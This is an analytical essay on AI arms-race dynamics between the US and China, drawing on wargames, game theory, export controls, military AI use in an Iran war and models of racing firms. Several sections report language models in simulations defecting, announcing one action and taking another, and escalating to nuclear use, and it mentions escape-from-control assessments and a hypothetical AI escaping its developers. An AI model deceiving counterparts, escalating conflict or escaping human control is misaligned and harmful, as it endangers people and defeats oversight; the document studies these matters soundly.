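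The games repeatedly featured races between companies, theft of research and late attempts at agreement. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, and usually at least one team secretly broke it. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. No team delayed deploying its most advanced system because of an immediate safety concern, although facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. Good outcomes nearly always required rivals to coordinate.

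These results should not be turned into probabilities for use as forecasts. If each of the 43 games had offered one independent chance to delay, a standard calculation would put the probability of a delay below about 7 percent, but only for these players under these rules. More games with the same rules and the same circle of players would make that figure more precise, but not a better forecast. The three facilitators helped to design the game, ran it and wrote up their impressions, and they had completed record forms for only 17 sessions. Groups of players came by word of mouth, many of them already interested in AI strategy or risk. The conference sessions all took place within effective altruism, a movement whose members are unusually worried about AI.

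Some of the recurring events also follow from the game's design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues built the game so that companies would outpace governments that failed to act early, and in play the companies usually did. The players' failure to delay is more interesting, because the rules allowed delay and many players knew the arguments for it. But they were near the end of an afternoon's game, were trying to win, and would not have to answer for their decisions afterwards. The wargame is most useful for finding problems that planners may have missed, such as an attack by the side that is losing.

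### Language models in dilemmas about AI

Researchers can now run such games thousands of times with language models as players. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short scenarios. To create them, they had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, match risks from a public catalogue of AI risks to six simple games, write a story for each match and discard the poor ones. The largest group was 490 prisoner's dilemmas.

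In one story, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival faces the same decision. Each side does best if it accelerates while the other accepts limits, and worst if it accepts limits while the other accelerates. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 chose to accept limits.

Across all the games, models chose the action that was best for both sides 61 percent of the time, but the average conceals huge differences:

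| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% |

Gemini 3 Flash followed the theory fairly closely, defecting when that was to its advantage and cooperating when it expected the same in return. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is always better for the individual player, than in the stag hunt. A model with a high score may still give a government bad advice. A minister who followed Claude's recommendation against a rival who followed Grok's would get the worst result in the story. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the average score fell by 6 points, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss.

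The models' choices depended heavily on wording. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the share of choices that were best for both sides by 10.6 percentage points across the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. When the researchers removed the story and left only the numbers, models defected in about 91 percent of prisoner's dilemmas. The incentives were the same in each version, so a model's restraint in one is poor evidence of what it would recommend in another.

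Cobben's team also told six of the models that an institution, such as a mediator or a binding contract, was in place. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised the average score by 31 points. In a prisoner's dilemma such advice changes no payoffs, so the gain there probably reflects the models' readiness to follow instructions. But in chicken, where mutual escalation is the worst outcome, a binding contract raised the rate of collisions from 6 to 38 percent, because models told that the other side would swerve often went straight ahead.

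### Simulated nuclear crises

Longer simulations let models build reputations and respond to threats. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarizes the earlier work. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios, and a team led by Max Lamparth found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. In 2025 Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's stayed cooperative even when this badly hurt their results.

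In the new study, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an "accident" replaced a choice with a more extreme one, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew it was an accident.

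At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases accidents pushed GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to the top of the scale. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time.

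Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of eight with a time limit. Its median peak escalation rose from nuclear signalling to strategic nuclear threats. In one open-ended scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon, while Claude and Gemini escalated quickly from the same starting point. Neither game had a higher authority, so the lack of one cannot explain the difference.

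Payne argues that the results challenge the idea of a strong taboo against nuclear use, but they may reflect the models and the game more than the strength of the taboo. Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) examined American Cold War wargames and found that the officials and experts who played them were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Payne's scenarios also gave the models reasons to fight. In one, the model playing a rising power was told that "this opportunity may not come again", and Claude cited that line when it escalated. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the rest of the story.

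### What carries over to governments

The most serious limit of all these studies is that their designers decide what each outcome is worth, so the results cannot show what governments want. They can still show how people handle a given dilemma, which is why the results on repetition and trust are the most useful.

The use of students may matter less than it seems. Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) compared many experiments and found that elites and ordinary people usually respond to experimental changes in similar ways. But their levels of cooperation may differ, because a government that trusts the wrong partner could lose a war rather than a few pounds, and it has spies, advisers and months to think. The direction of an effect, such as the fall in cooperation when monitoring is poor, is therefore more likely to carry over to governments than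 any specific rate of cooperation.

Language models have learned from the theory under test, which most human players have not. Payne's models reasoned about credibility and escalation much as Cold War strategists did, but their training data includes a great deal of Cold War strategy, so their agreement with it provides little independent support. The results are also specific to particular model versions, and the providers of Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro had withdrawn both models before Cobben's team could repeat its tests. These studies are better evidence about the advice a government might get from a particular model than about what governments would do without one.

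People and language models both tend to cooperate less when they know when a game will end. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared games that ended at random with games of a fixed length, and found that the prospect of further rounds reduced opportunism about as much as theory predicts. In fixed-length games, cooperation typically collapses near the end. Agreements in Intelligence Rising often broke down in the closing turns, and GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive when it had a deadline. Real states do not know when their rivalry will end, but a government that expects a rival to reach superintelligence by a certain year, and thinks the winner will then be unassailable, is in effect playing a game with a known last round.

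## How states are behaving over AI

Some American officials talk about AI as a contest that one side could win for good. On 8 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter", and that America's large defence budget would not protect it. A government that believed this would give up almost anything to stay ahead. But Bloomberg's *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* noted that he also seemed to be addressing Americans who object to large data centres in their neighbourhoods.

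Governments' actions are better evidence of an arms race than their statements. In an arms race, we would expect each side to speed up because the other does, seek a military advantage, and give up safety or money that it would otherwise have kept.

### Action and reaction over chips

The United States and China respond to each other's restrictions on chips and minerals. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. In autumn 2025 it extended its export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. China then imposed sweeping controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for weapons, cars and electronics, and President Trump announced a 100 percent tariff on all Chinese goods. AFP's *Fentanyl, beans and Ukraine* (2025) reported that both sides suspended their new export restrictions for a year after Trump met China's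 leader, Xi Jinping, on 30 October.

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where companies can rent computing power. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, China could readily retaliate by letting its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States resume, because the ban's suspension was about to expire.

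These measures are meant to slow the rival down, so they are closer to the mutual sabotage in Root's model than to the build-ups in Richardson's equations.

They have also affected what China builds. Bessent said in November that the H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy from the American chipmaker Nvidia, and that China was ordering few because it wanted its own chip industry. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes his estimate that China is "probably many years behind". Accepting worse chips now to depend less on a rival later is a response you would expect in an arms race, but it would also make commercial sense for any country whose supplier might cut it off.

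It is harder to show that either the United States or China develops AI faster because the other does. American companies build data centres mainly to win customers from one another, so they would still compete if China stopped developing AI. The historian Niall Ferguson, in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (2026), describes two races, one between about five American companies and one between the two countries.

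Two prominent Chinese figures, neither of whom speaks for the government, treat the American lead in AI as a reason for China to go faster. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, said that China is so committed to leading in AI because it would never let any country dominate the technology. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* reports his remarks alongside Bessent's claim that "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause". *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to pose the risks that worry Americans, and suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace".

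### The size of the American lead

In September 2026 Trump put the US lead over China at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". The hardware gap looks larger. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre. Comparing two sites does not, however, measure the two countries' total capacity.

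The gap between the models has sometimes been much smaller. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), cites figures in which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. These measures can all be right because they measure different things. Computing capacity limits how many experiments a country can run and how many customers it can serve. A test score shows only how good the country's best public model is, and a follower can raise that score by learning from the leader.

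One way to do this is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. On the day of Bessent's speech, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (small units of text) from American models since at least late 2024. They said the Chinese government might have known. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. One American official told Reuters it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

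The dispute matters for the exploitation argument because copying reduces the first-mover advantage. Elbaum (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that adversaries don't need to break into military systems if they can extract the logic of the public models those systems are built on. In the simplified race described earlier, two states are in a stag hunt whenever second place is worth more than 70 percent of first. If distillation lets a follower stay only a few months behind at a fraction of the cost, ordinary AI may already meet that condition. Superintelligence might not, if the leader kept its best systems to itself and improved them too quickly for anyone to copy.

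### AI in the war on Iran

Both armed forces want a military advantage from AI. On 9 January 2026 the US Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, signed a memorandum ordering American forces to become "AI-first". Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, noticed that the phrase "the AI arms race" appears there in a passage about system architecture, as a settled fact that needs no defence. In September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. On the Chinese side, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA, for *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, that the People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

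The United States has moved beyond researching and fielding military AI to using it in war. In the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American planners used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps choose targets. In earlier conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. With Maven, much of that work took minutes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven also contained Anthropic's model Claude, which ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026).

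This is exploitation by any of the definitions used so far. It is much weaker evidence of an arms race, because Iran had no comparable system that the United States needed to match. Competition with China may have helped to fund the technology, but American commanders used AI because it helped them choose targets faster against a weaker enemy, and they would have had that reason even if China had no AI.

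On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, but the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives an account from officials who took part in it. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Satellite images show walls between the two by about 2017. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. The site was therefore entered into Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

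The officials blamed old intelligence, the order for an overwhelming attack, which left less time to check targets, and staff who relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag out-of-date information. Hegseth had also cut the teams responsible for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 percent, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials said that humans, not AI, were to blame. UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

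These accounts conflict less than they seem to. People made the original mistake and failed to correct it. Software then let them process so many targets so quickly that a bad record could pass through every stage, and the people who might have caught it had lost their jobs or had no part in the planning. It's unclear whether a slower process would have saved the school, since officials could not say whether a civilian-harm review would have led anyone to question the target.

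Nothing published so far shows that an AI system decided on the attack. Central Command, which ran the operation, says humans kept the final authority over what to strike. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). If he is right, a rule that only requires a human to take part in every military decision would not have prevented the strike.

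### Autonomous weapons and the middle powers

Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human approving each strike. Governments have discussed limits on them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts had agreed on elements for a possible set of rules before the convention's review conference met in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to turn those elements into binding law.

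The conference ended early on 21 November with a promise to keep working until 2028 but no commitment to make the result binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. A single objection would have blocked it, because the treaty's members decide by consensus. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* adds that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed negotiations.

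The contrast with blinding lasers fits Lamberth and Scharre's view that military value matters most, because armies already use weapons with autonomous functions in Ukraine and elsewhere. The states that blocked the talks also have more to lose from a ban than most states that wanted one.

Middle powers that call for limits on AI may not be showing restraint. Trump says that no country is close to the United States and China in AI, and the rest of the world largely behaves as if he is right. Most governments cannot hope to build the leading model, so they choose between buying American systems, using the open models that Chinese companies publish, and pressing for rules that would bind the United States and China. A government gives up little by supporting a ban on something it could not have dominated. Ukraine is also a middle power, but it is at war, and its companies build semi-autonomous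 drones for the front line. This fits Waltz's view that the pressure to copy the best military methods varies with how exposed a state is.

### What governments give up to keep pace

American policy has moved away from caution, and defenders of the shift often cite China as the reason. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. That May, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on US state AI laws, but Congress did not enact it. Supporters had warned that the country would lose to China without it. DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reports that Trump has also called warnings of catastrophe a "hoax".

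Trump has supported some precautions. In June 2026 he signed an order asking some AI companies to let the government review powerful new models 30 days before releasing them. After the Shenzhen meeting he said he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). That is a commercial reason for going fast, and it would apply even without a foreign rival.

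Spending is a poor test for the same reason. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, which was still only about 0.2 percent of its total request. For 2026 it asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. Private companies spend far more on AI, but they expect to earn it back, so their spending isn't evidence of what a government is willing to sacrifice. Export controls are better evidence because they cost American chipmakers sales in one of the world's largest markets, and both Biden and Trump accepted some of that cost to hold China back.

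Recent evidence from China suggests that developers and the government are giving safety more attention. One analysis of 857 Chinese model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026 found that developers had published a safety report with only 3.6 percent of them, or about 31. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, describes a change that autumn. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, with tests by independent evaluators. DeepSeek paid an outside group to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control, Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of a new model, and Alibaba kept its most powerful model closed. In September the Chinese government added loss of control to its framework for AI safety, and officials later announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use.

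In Armstrong's model of a race, the weakest teams neglect safety the most because they have the least to lose. Chinese developers are behind but have been adding precautions, which counts against the idea that a country in second place must skip every precaution. However, publishing a report is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, and none of these companies has stopped training larger systems.

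Abiri argues that giving up AI regulation for the sake of security does not make a country more secure. The policy makes sense only if a faster country keeps its lead, if rules slow it down much, and if reaching advanced AI first without safeguards makes it safer. He disputes all three assumptions, arguing that rivals copy advances within months, that clear rules can speed up investment by reducing uncertainty, and that weak oversight helps hostile groups spread propaganda or design biological weapons. In the longer term, weak oversight might also leave states with systems that nobody can control.

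Abiri's strongest point is about the lead, and a rough calculation with Trump's figures supports it. If the United States is 12 to 18 months ahead, a 30-day review before release uses up between 5 and 8 percent of the lead, and less if developers keep working during the review. If the lead is only three months, the review uses up a third of it, but a lead that short was not worth much anyway. Abiri's evidence that regulation helps innovation is less persuasive, because much of it comes from environmental law. He also cannot rule out what worries officials most, a sudden jump in capability that makes a short lead permanent.

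### Whether companies invented the race

Critics say the story of an AI race describes American interests better than Chinese behaviour. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* begins the history in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. A year later, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators questioning him about a Facebook data scandal that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale AI had won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022.

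The article, which draws on a longer research paper, argues that the story may rest on basic misconceptions about China's priorities and has made cooperation harder. It also traces part of the Biden administration's thinking to research groups funded by the foundation Open Philanthropy, and discloses that the same foundation is Transformer's main funder.

The history shows convincingly that companies profited from talk of a race, but not that the talk is false. Wang's views have become more complicated. By November 2026, as Meta's chief AI officer, he was writing that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a vastly superior intelligence. Domestic politics seems to explain part of what officials say. *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, reports that Gallup found 71 percent of Americans opposed AI data centres in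 their area, which gives an administration that wants more data centres a good reason to talk about China.

A related view is that the United States and China are pursuing different goals in AI. The economist Kenneth Rogoff, in *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine*, contrasts American companies that keep their technology private with Chinese companies that publish theirs for anyone to use. A country seeking a decisive lead would not normally give away its best work. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 also focuses on spreading AI through factories, hospitals and government offices, which supports Rendall and colleagues' doubts that China is racing to build superintelligence.

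Rogoff still thinks the United States and China are in an arms race that neither is willing to slow. Publishing models can be a sensible strategy for the side that is behind, because it wins users and weakens the leader's business. Even if China wants AI mainly for its economy, the Pentagon can't easily tell, since the same models and chips have both commercial and military uses. A commercial race between two military rivals can therefore produce a security dilemma even if neither government intended one.

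### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have been talking about AI while they compete. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise required little of either country, because neither had been about to give AI that control, according to Biden's national security adviser (Bloomberg, *Biden, Xi Agree They Won't Give AI Control Over Nuclear Weapons*, 2024). In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue between their governments, and negotiators held a first session in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington.

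What the two sides put in writing is much narrower than what American officials have said aloud.

| Meeting | In writing | Only in remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange by November; a channel for AI incidents | Bessent: talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents, and cyber and biological weapons reaching non-state groups |
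| Shenzhen, November 2026 | China's account: closer coordination on safety risks, and AI always under human control | Trump: "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations"; Bessent: humans involved in any military decision that AI makes |

The September agreement is the firmer of the two because both governments published it. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House text, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives a matching Chinese version. But InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report, notes that the White House did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share.

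If an AI system escaped its developers and attacked computers in another country, a working channel between the two governments could still help, because a quick explanation might stop the attacked country from thinking the attack was deliberate. The channel would not limit the race, however. The world's nuclear arsenals kept growing for more than twenty years after Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963.

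The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions is weaker. Bessent described it on television on 20 November, but VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks. As Udinmwen notes, the governments would still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. Bessent also said the understanding had nothing to do with competition in AI, where "We must stay ahead". In Baliga and Sjöström's model, such talk helps only if each side already thinks the other is very unlikely to arm no matter what its rival does, and Washington and Beijing do not appear to think that of each other.

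Each government suspects that the other's calls for restraint are a trick. After the September summit, Trump told reporters that the Chinese "want to stop our progress because we're leading", and that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes him refusing to share more with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Beijing has seen calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. The suspicion has some basis, because a pause would affect the two sides differently. It would give China time to catch up if only the United States kept to it, and would freeze the American lead if both did.

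### Which game the evidence fits

The strong version of the exploitation argument needs a prisoner's dilemma, where both states would still prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Some of Trump's remarks suggest that he doesn't have that preference. If warnings of catastrophe are a hoax and the United States is comfortably ahead, a race is better for it than a mutual pause. Game theorists call this deadlock, and it might look like this:

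| Deadlock | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both sides race here, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but each gets a payoff of 3, compared with 2 under mutual restraint. Inspections and repeated play cannot help, because both sides do better by racing than by mutual restraint. The result would change only if leaders came to believe something different about the danger or the prize.

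By contrast, Bessent's remark that America can't pause because China won't, taken literally, makes American racing depend on what China does. It leaves open whether the United States would stop if China did. The remark fits a stag hunt, but it also fits a prisoner's dilemma in which Bessent finds it more polite to blame China than to say the United States would race anyway. Two members of the same administration may be playing different games, or one of them may be choosing his words for a different audience. The Chinese government has said more in favour of human control, but this has not yet required it to give up anything.

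The conduct of the United States and China can't settle whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because states that don't trust each other race in both games. Suppose an observer thinks the two games are equally likely, and that states in a stag hunt would trust each other enough to hold back only 10 percent of the time. Seeing the states race should raise the observer's estimated probability of a prisoner's dilemma from 50 to 53 percent. If states in a stag hunt would hold back 80 percent of the time, the same observation should raise it to 83 percent. Racing is therefore strong evidence of a prisoner's dilemma only when the states had good reason to trust each other, which the United States and China did not have in 2026.

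On balance, the evidence fits a competition in which the leader does not currently want to slow down and the follower does not think it can risk doing so. The two governments seem to want the same thing on narrower dangers, such as accidents and weapons reaching terrorists, so a stag hunt describes those better. Testing whether the larger contest is also a stag hunt would require showing a government that its rival had really stopped and seeing whether it kept going. Trump's refusal to open American AI to China makes such a test less likely, but does not settle what the result would be. A state might refuse because it intends to race regardless, or because inspectors would learn too much. Coe and Vaynman's model predicts refusals of the second kind even between states that would both prefer a deal.

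## How competition constrains AI developers

People who build a dangerous technology often say that if they don't, someone else will. This is the exploitation argument applied to one company or one engineer, and it is usually called replaceability. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, relies on a version of it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", though he adds that building it too fast is reckless.

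A developer's decision not to build a technology can make a difference even if someone else may well build it. The other developer may build it later, take more or less care, or decide to stop too.

### What one developer's restraint achieves

Suppose developer A could now build a system with a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Its rival, B, is less careful, and the same system from B would carry a 15 percent risk. Each month of delay lets safety researchers lower either risk by half a percentage point. In this invented example, A's choice depends on how much riskier B's system would be and how quickly delay reduces the risk.

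| What happens | Delay | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| A builds now | None | 10% |
| A stops, and B turns out to be as careful as A | 3 months | 8.5% |
| A stops, and B builds with less care | 3 months | 13.5% |
| A stops, and B builds with less care but was far behind | 12 months | 9% |
| A and B both wait, then A builds | 12 months | 4% |

If B is careless and only three months behind, A makes the world more dangerous by stopping. Stopping would lower the risk only if B were more than ten months behind. But B might stop too. If the chance that B follows is p, the risk after A stops is 4p + 13.5(1 − p) percent, which is below the 10 percent risk of continuing when p is above about 0.37. A should therefore stop if it sees a 40 percent chance that B will follow, even though B is more likely to continue.

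ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports Amodei's rough estimate that the American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to twelve months. By that estimate, competitors would soon catch up with an American company that stopped alone.

The gap between two companies can understate how much delay the leader would cause by stopping, however, because followers train on the leader's outputs, hire its staff and show investors its results. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If B is three months behind only because it copies A, it might need a year to make the same progress alone, and in the example a year's delay is enough to make stopping the better choice. The gap can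 also overstate the value of stopping, because if A employs many of the best safety researchers and shuts down, each month of delay will achieve less.

Every leading company can argue that its own withdrawal would hardly delay the technology. If there are five such companies, each may be right, even though the technology would be delayed by years if all five withdrew. This is a good reason to doubt what one company can achieve alone, but also a reason to seek an agreement.

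The philosopher Bernard Williams objected to this kind of reasoning on other grounds in 1973. In his example, George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, hears of a job developing them. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it. If only outcomes matter, George should accept. Williams thought this overlooked George's special responsibility for his own actions, which someone can act on by refusing even if they agree that refusing will change nothing.

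### Physicists who faced the choice

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had given up its attempt, and he left Los Alamos that December. His departure did not delay the bomb, because the project employed many other physicists and was seven months from its first test. Nobody followed him, partly because he had agreed not to discuss his reasons and his colleagues heard that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

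Rotblat's case also casts doubt on how seriously people take the replaceability argument when they use it. Many of the scientists had joined for the same reason he had. By the end of 1944 no enemy was close to a bomb, but almost all of them carried on. Rotblat later recalled that some were curious whether the bomb would work, some wanted to leave questions about its use until after the war, and some feared for their careers.

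In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, tried to influence the government from inside. In their report, they accepted that other countries would build the bomb and estimated that these countries could overcome the American head start in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about four years later. But Franck's committee used this premise to argue for restraint. They argued that because the United States could not keep its monopoly, its safety would depend on an international agreement, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed to reach one. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. Four senior physicists advised the government that no demonstration was likely to end the war, and American aircraft bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945.

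Neither leaving nor staying to argue changed the decision. Rotblat had more influence later, when he signed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto and helped found the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists discussed arms control. He shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash in 1995.

### Two firms that can slow down

The head of a leading AI company has some control over the pace of AI development, whereas none of these physicists could slow the bomb by working more slowly. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would choose to slow down. Each firm in their model can change its speed at any time, whereas their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, treated a decision to stop as irreversible.

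A firm's capability grows at a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). The safety threshold is the level of capability that researchers and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. The frontier is the capability of whichever firm is ahead. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier passes it, disaster can strike at any moment, with a probability per unit of time called the hazard. The hazard stays level or rises as the frontier moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A pause does not remove the risk immediately, because a system that is already too capable remains dangerous until the threshold catches up.

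Before any disaster, a firm with capability A₁ and a rival with capability A₂ earns profits at the rate

exp(αA₁ − βA₂).

Here α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β measures how much it loses from its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

If both race, profits grow at the rate α − β. If both pace, meaning that they advance exactly as fast as safety, profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no risk. Let r be the rate at which firms discount future profits. A constant hazard λ has the same effect as extra discounting, so for each unit of current profit the firms can expect

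racing together: 1/[r − (α − β) + λ]

pacing together: 1/[r − g(α − β)].

Pacing together is at least as good as racing together when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

For g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.1, the right side is 0.05, or roughly a 5 percent chance of disaster a year. When the hazard rises with the gap, Fudenberg and Koh instead use the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

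This inequality alone does not make pacing an equilibrium, because it omits what each firm might gain by breaking away while the other held back, as in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In this model, pacing does become an equilibrium at the same cutoff, but only because each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. If each threatens to race forever after a breach, a firm that breaks away has no time to build a lead and gets no more than it would from a mutual race.

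Racing can be an equilibrium at the same hazard. If the rival always races, a firm that is slightly ahead can slow to the speed of safety and keep everyone safe until the rival catches up. The firm gives up growth of (1 − g)α and, unlike in joint pacing, doesn't benefit from the rival slowing too. Slowing is worthwhile only if the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α, which is 0.1 if α is 0.2 and β is 0.1.

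| Effective hazard per year | What the firms can settle on |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 5% to 10% | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 10% | Pacing, but not racing whatever happens |

In the middle range, the firms face something like a stag hunt, because each would prefer that both slow down but neither can make that happen alone.

The model also shows that the replaceability argument is right for a firm that is level with or behind a rival that keeps racing. The danger depends on the firm in front, so that firm would not reduce it by slowing down. A leader can reduce the danger, but only until the rival draws level. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader facing a rival committed to racing would earn 0.3448 per unit of current profit by racing and 0.3396 by pacing until the rival caught up. The slowdown would cost the leader about 1.5 percent of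 its value and provide a short period of safety. If the rival were willing to pace after catching up, the same slowdown would lead to permanent safety.

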